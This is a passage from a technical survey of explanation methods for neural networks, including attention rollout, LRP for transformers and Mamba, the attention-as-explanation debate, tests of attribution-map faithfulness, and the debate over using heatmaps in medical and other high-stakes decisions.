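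Residual connections can make the calculation of the relevance R_b unstable. Suppose a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, and the result has a relevance of 1. Dividing the relevance in proportion gives 1,000 to one term and −999 to the other. These still sum to 1, but such large numbers make the later steps unstable. Chefer and colleagues rescale them, which here gives each term about 0.5. This makes the calculation stable, but the scores no longer show that the two terms had opposite signs.

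They tested the method on ViT-base, an image transformer, by hiding pixels in order of their scores and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they hid the highest-scoring pixels first, where a lower area is better, the area was 17.0 for the new method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the raw weights of the last layer. When they hid the lowest-scoring pixels first, where a higher area is better, it was 54.2 for the new method and 53.1 for rollout. These gains over rollout are modest, perhaps because many of the photographs show one main object, so a map without a target class often highlights the right region. In photographs of two objects, rollout necessarily gave the same map for both classes, while the new method gave a different map for each.

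The gradients and relevance seem to matter more than the multiplication across layers. Using only the last layer reduced the share of pixels correctly assigned to object or background from 79.7% to 78.3%. Rollout achieved 73.5%. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), by the same three researchers, extends the approach to models that combine images with text and to encoder-decoder models.

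### LRP rules for attention layers

Other researchers have extended LRP to pass relevance through the whole transformer to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this requires new rules for normalization layers and for products of two computed quantities, such as an attention weight and a value. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two sets of rules, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, that treat these products differently.

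CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. For the "positive" logit of "Film drags", the map is (0.4, −0.6). If we delete "film", all the weight moves to "drags" and the logit falls from −0.2 to −3. If we delete "drags", the logit rises to 0.5. Occlusion by deletion therefore gives (2.8, −0.7). The word "film" matters mostly because it draws weight away from "drags", which CP-LRP does not count.

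AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the query–key products z, using a rule derived from a Taylor approximation:

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(α_i) − α_i · sum over j of R(α_j))

In the example, the two weights have relevances of 0.2 and −0.3. The query–key product for "film" receives a relevance of 1.39 · (0.2 − 0.8 · (−0.1)), or about 0.39. The product for "drags" is zero, so its relevance is also zero. Under this rule, "film" receives relevance for attracting weight, but the scores now depend on treating a query–key product of zero as neutral.

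With an equal split, the relevance each factor receives also depends on how a programmer writes the calculation. If a model computes x·y·z by multiplying x and y first, z receives half of the relevance and x and y receive a quarter each. If it multiplies y and z first, x receives half instead. Both orders compute the same function, so AttnLRP's rule for products isn't implementation invariant.

Such methods take little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of AttnLRP in one backward pass by changing the derivatives at the non-linear, attention and normalization layers and multiplying the result by the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for elementary operations such as multiplication instead of for whole layers. A new kind of layer needs no new rule if its operations already have rules.

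Results for LRP on transformers can look contradictory because the name covers different rules. In Chefer and colleagues' test, LRP with a rule designed for ReLU networks had the worst score of the six methods, 41.9, when they hid the highest-scoring pixels first. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* cites an earlier comparison in which LRP with rules for transformers beat rollout, other attention-based methods and gradient × input. The second result is more relevant to how people now use LRP.

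### Models without explicit attention

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that has no attention layers. It reads the input in order and updates a hidden state h. Stefani and colleagues give its recurrence as

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

The matrices B_t and C_t, and the step size that determines A_t, depend on the current input. Substituting each state into the next shows that the output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs:

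y_t = sum over s ≤ t of C_t·(A_t · … · A_(s+1))·B_s·x_s

The factors in front of x_s act like attention weights. For example, if every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, an input three steps back has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125. The Mamba-Attention method displays these implicit weights. Like a transformer's weights, they have no target neuron, and they omit the later steps of the calculation.

*MambaLRP* (2024) applies relevance propagation to the model instead. The main difficulty is that Mamba multiplies y_t by a gate, another number computed from the input. Suppose y_t is 3, the gate is 2, and their product, 6, has a relevance of 6. A rule that assigns the full relevance to each factor would double the total. MambaLRP treats the gate as a constant, so y_t receives 6 and the gate receives 0. It does the same for the sigmoid inside Mamba's activation function, SiLU(x) = x·σ(x). The relevance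 then adds up correctly, but a word that affected the output only by changing a gate's value receives none, just as CP-LRP assigns none to words that act by shifting attention.

Stefani and colleagues also describe LaTIM, which rewrites Mamba's computation as separate contributions from each token. LaTIM gave more detailed maps than either of the other methods in its developers' tests on translation and retrieval-based generation. The decomposition is approximate because SiLU is non-linear.

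### Jain and Wallace: attention is not explanation

The dispute began with older models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with one attention layer. By "explanation" they meant a faithful account of why the model made its prediction, in which the highlighted words are responsible for the output. They argued that if attention weights provide such an account, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

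"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights had a τ of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about baseball or hockey, τ was between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention weights.

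Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because its vector for one word can contain information from every other word. When they replaced it with a simple layer that processed each word separately, τ between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews.

They then changed the weights directly while holding the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights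 for positive cases did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to determine the prediction.

These experiments show that the weights often made little difference to the prediction, but measuring the change in probability makes the difference look smaller than it is. When a probability is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any value up to 0.02. The logit can then rise from −4.6 to −3.9, or fall without limit, and the prediction still counts as unchanged. In the review above, shuffling typically changed the probability by 0.006, which is small but more than half of the original value.

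### Wiegreffe and Pinter: it depends on the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with the rest of its parameters, so replacing them one input at a time does not show that any model would produce the replacements. They also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, because "explanation" can mean either a faithful account of the model's reasoning or one that people find plausible, and there can be more than one plausible account.

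"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first was to retrain the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention barely improved the model's performance on that task, so the paper dropped the dataset as a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

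They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights varied surprisingly little for short film reviews but a lot for records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less striking.

Another test used the attention weights in a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On the IMDb reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task.

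Finally, they trained a whole model to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, the attention weights of one such model differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. But when they gave the simpler model weights from an adversarial model like this, it scored only 0.700, worse than with equal weights.

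Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to show that ordinary training finds meaningful weights that an adversary cannot easily replace. This is good evidence that the weights often mark informative words, but weaker evidence that the original model based a particular prediction on those words, because it comes from a different, simpler model. The adversarial model also gives some support to Jain and Wallace, since it shows that a network can predict well with weights that are a poor guide to which words are informative. Presumably its recurrent layers move the useful information to whichever positions have large weights.

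*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different weights. The adversarial result may therefore not extend beyond classification.

### Lopardo and colleagues: a comparison on one model

Both sides relied on experiments. Lopardo and colleagues instead derived formulas for a transformer with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. For one head, the gradient with respect to the vector e_t at position t is

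α_t · [ W_vᵀ·Wᵀ + (1/√d) · W·(v_t − v̄) · W_kᵀ·q ]

Here W is the output layer, W_v and W_k produce the values and keys, and v̄ is the weighted average of all the values. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value. The second term is the effect of changing the word's attention weight, and this effect depends on how the word's value differs from v̄.

For "Film drags", the average value has an effect of −0.2 on the logit. The effect of the value for "film" is 0.7 above this average, and that for "drags" is 2.8 below it. Multiplying these differences by the attention weights gives 0.56 and −0.56. Raising the query–key product for "film" by 0.01 therefore raises the logit by about 0.0056, because weight moves from "drags" to "film".

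Attention weights and gradients often correlate because α_t multiplies the rest of the formula. But the rest can reverse the sign of the result or reduce it to zero, and the weights alone don't show this. LIME's approximate formula for this model also multiplies each attention weight by the word's value and the output layer.

Lopardo and colleagues applied the methods to the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The attention weights ranked "popular" highest, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. LIME and gradient × input also showed that "questionable" made the prediction more negative, which attention weights cannot show.

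They concluded that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights, but that no method is entirely satisfactory. They think an explanation should reflect how the model turns the input into the output, including the steps after attention. Their derivation covers one layer without residual connections or feed-forward networks, so the exact formulas do not apply to large models. Their objection to attention weights still applies, because a deeper model has more steps that the weights leave out.

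Neely and colleagues later concluded that agreement between explanation methods is not a sound criterion without a known correct answer, which weakens Jain and Wallace's first test. A low correlation between attention weights and gradients shows that at least one of them is a poor measure of importance, but not which one.

### Current language and vision models

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Among prompts where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A picture of these weights would look the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. Averaging over heads may have hidden a difference in a few of them, but published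 attention pictures often use the same averaging. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate which information the model used.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the best recent case for rollout on image models. It argues that rollout stays closer to the model's computation than gradient-based methods do, because the attention matrices control how information moves from the patches to the classification position. The paper accepts that rollout doesn't distinguish between classes. This is a reasonable defence of rollout as a description of routing, but a defect detector might use the same patch for both "scratched" and "undamaged", and an inspector would want to know which of the two the patch supported.

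*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned image transformers to make their attention more like people's, and measured the models' attention with rollout. An attention map that resembles human gaze may still not show what decided the label, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models show that training can change attention weights greatly without changing the predictions.

Comparisons that include a target class tend to favour methods that use one. Stefani and colleagues cite a study of medical images in which a method combining gradients with LRP was more faithful than LIME and rollout, and they used gradient-weighted relevance for their own transformers. The experiments in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* used a convolutional network without self-attention, so they are not evidence about attention weights.

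### Where attention weights belong

The two sides disagree partly because they expect different things from an explanation. Attention weights correctly describe one step of the model's computation, and they can help people form a plausible account of it. But if an explanation must give each input feature's contribution to a chosen output, attention weights don't qualify, for the reasons shown in "Film drags", even if they correlate well with importance on some tasks.

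Attention weights are intrinsic to the model, but attention rollout is a post-hoc method because people read and combine the weights only after training. It is also local and model-specific.

| Method | What it reads | Target neuron | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | One layer's weights | No | No |
| Attention rollout | Weights from all layers | No | No |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | Weights, gradients and relevance | Yes | No, positive part only |
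| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | Neuron values and model weights | Yes | Yes |
| MambaLRP | Neuron values and model weights | Yes | Yes |

Deng and colleagues count attention as a family of attribution methods, but the methods in the first two rows of the table have no target neuron, and a contribution has to be a contribution to some target. A rollout picture is better labelled a map of how information moved between positions.

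## Tests of whether the maps are right

A trained network doesn't come with a correct map to check an explanation against. Even for the small network, where we can read every weight, (1, 1, 2) and (1.33, 0.67, 2) are both defensible maps for A. With an image classifier that has millions of weights, nobody knows in advance which pixels mattered, so researchers test maps indirectly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

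A map can be correct in two senses. It can show what really determines the label, such as the shape of a bird's beak, or what the model used, which could be the branch under the bird. A faithful map is correct in the second sense, so it highlights the branch if that is what the model used.

### Deleting high-scoring features

A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest and records the output after each removal. If the map ranks the features well, the output should fall quickly. Chefer and colleagues used this test to compare their method with attention rollout.

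For output A of the small network at (2, 1, 2), the Shapley map (1, 1, 2) ranks x3 first. Removing x3 lowers A from 4 to 2, removing x1 next lowers it to 0, and removing x2 leaves it at 0. The gradient map (2, 2, 1) ranks x3 last. Removing x1 lowers A from 4 to 2, removing x2 next leaves it at 2, and removing x3 lowers it to 0. The Shapley map does better because removing x2 after x1 has no further effect.

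The test uses only the order of the scores, so a map of (1, 1, 100) would do exactly as well as (1, 1, 2). A gradient describes small changes and the test makes large ones, so the gradient's poor result isn't evidence of an error. A method that searches for the features whose removal lowers the output most is bound to do well, because the test uses the same definition of importance.

Like occlusion, deletion creates unnatural inputs. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a variant called remove and retrain (ROAR). They delete the high-scoring features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model has seen damaged images in training, but it is not the model that the maps explained. If two features carry the same information, the new model can learn to use the second when the first is deleted, so the deletion seems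 harmless even if the original model relied on the first.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that uses the sizes of the scores. It draws random sets of n features, for a chosen n, and measures how much the output falls when all the features in a set are replaced with their baseline values. The result is the correlation, across the sets, between this fall and the sum of the set's scores.

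With n = 2, the small network has three sets:

| Pair removed | Fall in A | Sum of Shapley values | Sum for integrated gradients | Sum for gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| x1 and x3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 6 |
| x2 and x3 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Correlation with the fall | | 1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |

Shapley values get a perfect correlation here, although they predict a fall of 3 for two pairs whose removal lowers A by 4. Such errors don't lower the correlation as long as the larger sums go with the larger falls. With n = 1 the test can't rank the methods, because removing any one feature lowers A by 2.

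The best-scoring method usually depends on n, the number of features removed. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion tends to do best for small sets of features and integrated gradients for larger ones. This is useful to someone who knows how many features they care about, but it doesn't identify one method as best overall. Like the deletion test, this test relies on a baseline and on unnatural inputs.

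### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that changes the network instead of removing features. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and computed a new map at each stage. The random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps change when a network's upper layers are made random. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, which fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation largely recovers the input image. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a second version of the test with a network trained on shuffled labels.

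The post-hoc methods that failed the 2018 test produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Hatherley and colleagues overstate this result by describing it as true of post-hoc methods in general.

In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld questioned how much the test can establish, arguing that the original experiments confounded the method with the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to the object, and similar maps could then be right for both. Some of the original conclusions did not hold on tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed.

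Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomising the weights in a network's upper layers preserves much of its behaviour. Hidden units with large values still tend to contribute most to the output. In the small network, h2 is 2 and h1 is 1. If we draw both of A's weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, h2 still makes the larger contribution, positive or negative, about 70% of the time. A faithful map would then usually still show x3 as the strongest influence.

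They also found that uninformative, noise-like maps score very well on the test, because noise changes completely whenever the weights do. The test therefore gives good reason to distrust a map that never changes, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Grids of images

Another approach is to build a test case where part of the correct answer is known. In the basic grid test, a researcher joins photographs of different classes into one image, such as a 2 by 2 grid, and computes the map for one class. The result is the share of the map's positive scores that falls in the cell showing that class. A map with equal positive scores everywhere would get 25% on a 2 by 2 grid.

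However, the network might use the other cells too. A lawn in the neighbouring photograph could raise the score for "dog", and a faithful map would then highlight it. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele dealt with this by changing the network so that it processes each cell separately and each class score depends on only one cell. Anything the map highlights outside that cell must then be wrong.

The plain gradient passes this stricter test automatically, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Grad-CAM can fail it, because it averages a channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying by the channel's values. Suppose a channel has two cells, both with the value 3, and the gradient is 2 in the connected cell and 0 in the disconnected one. The average gradient is 1, so both cells get a score of 3, and half of the total falls on a cell that can't affect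 the output.

Rao and colleagues also compared the methods at the same layers of the network. Otherwise, differences between Grad-CAM and a method that scores pixels would partly reflect the choice of layer. Every grid test has the weakness that it checks only which cell the map highlights, so a map that highlights a dog's collar instead of the dog gets a perfect score if both are in the right photograph.

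### Synthetic data with known answers

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues went further and constructed a complete reference map. They used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with separate beaks, eyes, feet, tails, wings and bodies. Each species has its own combination of parts. A program can erase a part and draw the background behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image with an erased wing is similar to images the network was trained on. The correct value for every pixel of a part is the drop in the class score when that part is erased.

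The first test used birds reduced to black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. The second used time series made from the silhouettes by measuring the distance from each silhouette's centre to each point on its outline. The third used tables with three columns, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct score for a column in this test is the change in the output when the column's value falls by one step.

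The main measure adds up, over all the features, the smaller of the map's share and the reference map's share. It is 1 when the two agree completely. A dash means that they did not test the method on that kind of data:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
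| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives its scores from rules that it learns near the input.

The tabular test's definition of the correct answer almost guarantees the gradient's high score of 0.980. That answer comes from lowering a column by 0.01, which measures the slope, as the gradient does. For A in the small network, such steps would give scores in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, the same as the gradient. The Shapley map (1, 1, 2) would get only 0.7, although it correctly divides the rise from the baseline. The test therefore measures how well a method recovers sensitivity, and it penalizes methods designed to measure contributions.

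All the methods did poorly on silhouettes, and the differences between them mean little. The standard deviation for the gradient and integrated gradients was about 0.43, larger than the average. A second measure, which checks whether a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, reversed the ranking. LIME got 0.932 and KernelSHAP 0.848, while the gradient got 0.500, which is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP rated segments of the image instead of single pixels, and the segmentation had already separated the bird from the background, so they found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

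KernelSHAP's 0.007 on time series probably has a similar cause. The method treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, and removing one step from a smooth outline changes very little. The windowed version of T-SHAP, which scores stretches of the series together, got 0.424.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method works best everywhere, and the table supports that. Their design avoids unnatural inputs, an advance over deletion tests. But someone still has to define the correct score, and defining it by erasing one part at a time follows the same rule as occlusion, so it has the same problem with joint effects.

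### The disagreement problem

A user with a real model usually has no reference map, only the outputs of several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Most counted it as a disagreement when the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

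Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two maps have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.
- Rank correlation compares the two rankings of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both maps put in the same order.

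One study applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to models trained on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. It was severe on news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.

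Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. The comparison used the top five of seven features, and two random sets of five would have an average agreement of about 0.71 and a minimum of 0.6.

On the COMPAS and credit data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things.

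The choice of features also affected how closely the methods agreed. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting maps and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, a match with their own intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. Choosing the map that matches intuition is the worst of these habits because it tends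 to hide cases where the model has learned something unexpected.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of it. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting maps, but similarity doesn't make the maps faithful, and the training changes the model that users wanted to explain.

### An impossibility theorem

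People often use a map to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this can fail completely for methods with two properties, completeness and what they call linearity. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

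The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the part of the range that the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

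Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. The user may apply any rule to the map. Judged by its worst case over all the possible models, the rule satisfies

rate of correct detections ≤ rate of false alarms

Tossing a coin does equally well.

The idea of the proof is visible with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

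p(x) = x / 2

q(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

r(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in each. But at x = 2, p is rising, q is flat and r is falling. The score therefore can't be used to tell the three functions apart.

With more features, the proof can use models that ignore every feature except the one being scored, and linearity then gives that feature the same score as before. The construction also works in reverse. If we change p only near the baseline, so that it starts at −5, the score becomes 6 even though p is unchanged near the input.

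The theorem means that, without knowing more about the model, a user can't infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that changing the feature would leave the output the same. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The values alone can't support that conclusion.

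A worst case over all possible models may not be representative of the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then checked how well the maps predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, though these tests concerned single pixels, and few people use a heatmap to learn about one pixel.

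The maps still have several uses. A complete map divides up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which is all that its definition guarantees. For a linear model, the common methods recover the effect of each change exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable, and it distinguishes p, q and r, with slopes of 0.5, 0 and −1.

For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would reverse a refusal, for example, should try some higher incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. If a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs five runs.

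Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This differs from the actual theorem, which applies to integrated gradients and SHAP because they satisfy both properties at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It presents the result by Bilodeau and colleagues as a less surprising one about highly complex models, but p, q and r are not complex. Its positive result for scoring groups of features is more useful.

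### Comparing maps with human gaze

In October 2026, Stefani and colleagues compared maps with recordings of where people looked. They used a convolutional network (ResNet50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba. The recordings came from 25 non-experts identifying bird species, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people looking freely at faces. None of the networks was trained on the gaze data.

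For each kind of image, the table gives the maps' Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two maps distribute their scores identically, and their correlation across pixels. In the "frozen" transformer, training changed only the final layer and the classification position.

| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces | X-ray accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 78.5% |
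| ResNet50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 78.5% |
| Transformer, gradient-weighted relevance | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 81.3% |
| Frozen transformer, same method | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 73.8% |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 | 63.6% |

ResNet50's maps were closest to human gaze on birds and faces. On X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps had the highest similarity to human gaze but a correlation with it of about zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as a map that covers the right region with the wrong intensities. A nearly uniform map could also produce this result, so the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. For example, if the gaze recording divides four regions as (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and a map divides them as (0.24, 0.26, 0.26, 0.24), the similarity is about 0.96 and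 the correlation is 0.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the network from that of the explanation method, because each type of network had its own methods. For ResNet50 on X-rays, changing only the method raised its maps' similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.55 with Grad-CAM to 0.64 with Ablation-CAM and 0.74 with Score-CAM.

Even without these problems, agreement with people would not show that a map is faithful to the network. On faces, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet50's maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. ResNet50 recognized about 96% of the expressions correctly. If it relies on the mouth, a faithful map should differ from where people looked, and a method that moved the bright area to the eyes would match people better but misrepresent the network. A method that always highlighted the centre of the face, regardless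 of the network, might also match people well.

More human-like maps did not indicate a better classifier either. On X-rays, Vision Mamba had the most human-like maps and the lowest accuracy, and freezing the transformer raised its similarity to humans from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human behaviour does not make one combination of network and method better than another.

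### Whether to rely on maps in high-stakes decisions

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, and instead use models they can read. Rudin argued that an explanation can't be fully faithful to a model without being the model, and that a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same.

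Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, especially on tables whose columns have a clear meaning. This is the strongest part of her case. If a short list of rules predicts reoffending as accurately as an opaque model, a court gains nothing from the opaque model and has to trust a doubtful explanation. The argument is weaker for X-rays, because a short list of rules about pixels won't find a tumour.

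Gradients depend on the model's own weights. They are therefore a counterexample to a stronger criticism, reported by Hatherley and colleagues, that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. A more careful objection is that an explanation can be correct without justifying the model's output. For example, a map can correctly show that a shadow on the lung raised the score for pneumonia without giving a doctor any reason to believe that the patient has it.

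Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They point out that doctors' own explanations often don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and that other clinicians rely on them anyway. They also argue that an imperfect explanation can still help a doctor predict how the system will respond, notice its mistakes and defend a decision, especially alongside information about how the developers built and tested the system. They see opacity as a collection of problems, and argue that no single remedy has to solve them all.

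The comparison with doctors is only partly convincing. A colleague can question a doctor further and hold the doctor responsible for the answer, but can't do either with a heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a justification unconnected to the real reason is a poor guide to action, since removing the stated reason wouldn't change the decision. Researchers can test whether maps help doctors in practice, so that claim is easier to assess.

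### Whether maps help people predict or correct a model

The experiments that Hatherley and colleagues cite had mixed results. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Senoner and colleagues reported in 2024 that radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the system's output alone. The experts were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

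This is the best evidence for using maps in medicine, but it shows only that they are useful, not that they are faithful to the network. A heatmap might help by drawing the radiologist's attention to a suspicious area, even if the network used something else. Comparing real heatmaps with outlines of the same lesions drawn by another program would help to separate this effect from any benefit of seeing what the network used.

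Other studies found no benefit or found harm. Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations sometimes lowered the joint accuracy of people and the system. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations, which gave no information about a recommendation, produced about as much trust as real ones. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern.

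That last result seems to conflict with Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment, in which Grad-CAM maps revealed that a classifier was using gender to tell doctors from nurses. The results may differ because a bright patch on a face is easy to interpret, while a misleading pattern that nobody suspects, such as a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner, is much harder to recognize in a heatmap.

The evidence on overreliance is mixed too. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations sometimes made people less likely to accept a system's wrong answers. Vered and colleagues found that year that explanations did not reduce automation bias (accepting a machine's answer instead of checking it) and sometimes increased it. Hatherley and colleagues recommend that developers make doctors record their own diagnosis, or wait 30 seconds, before the system shows its answer and the heatmap.
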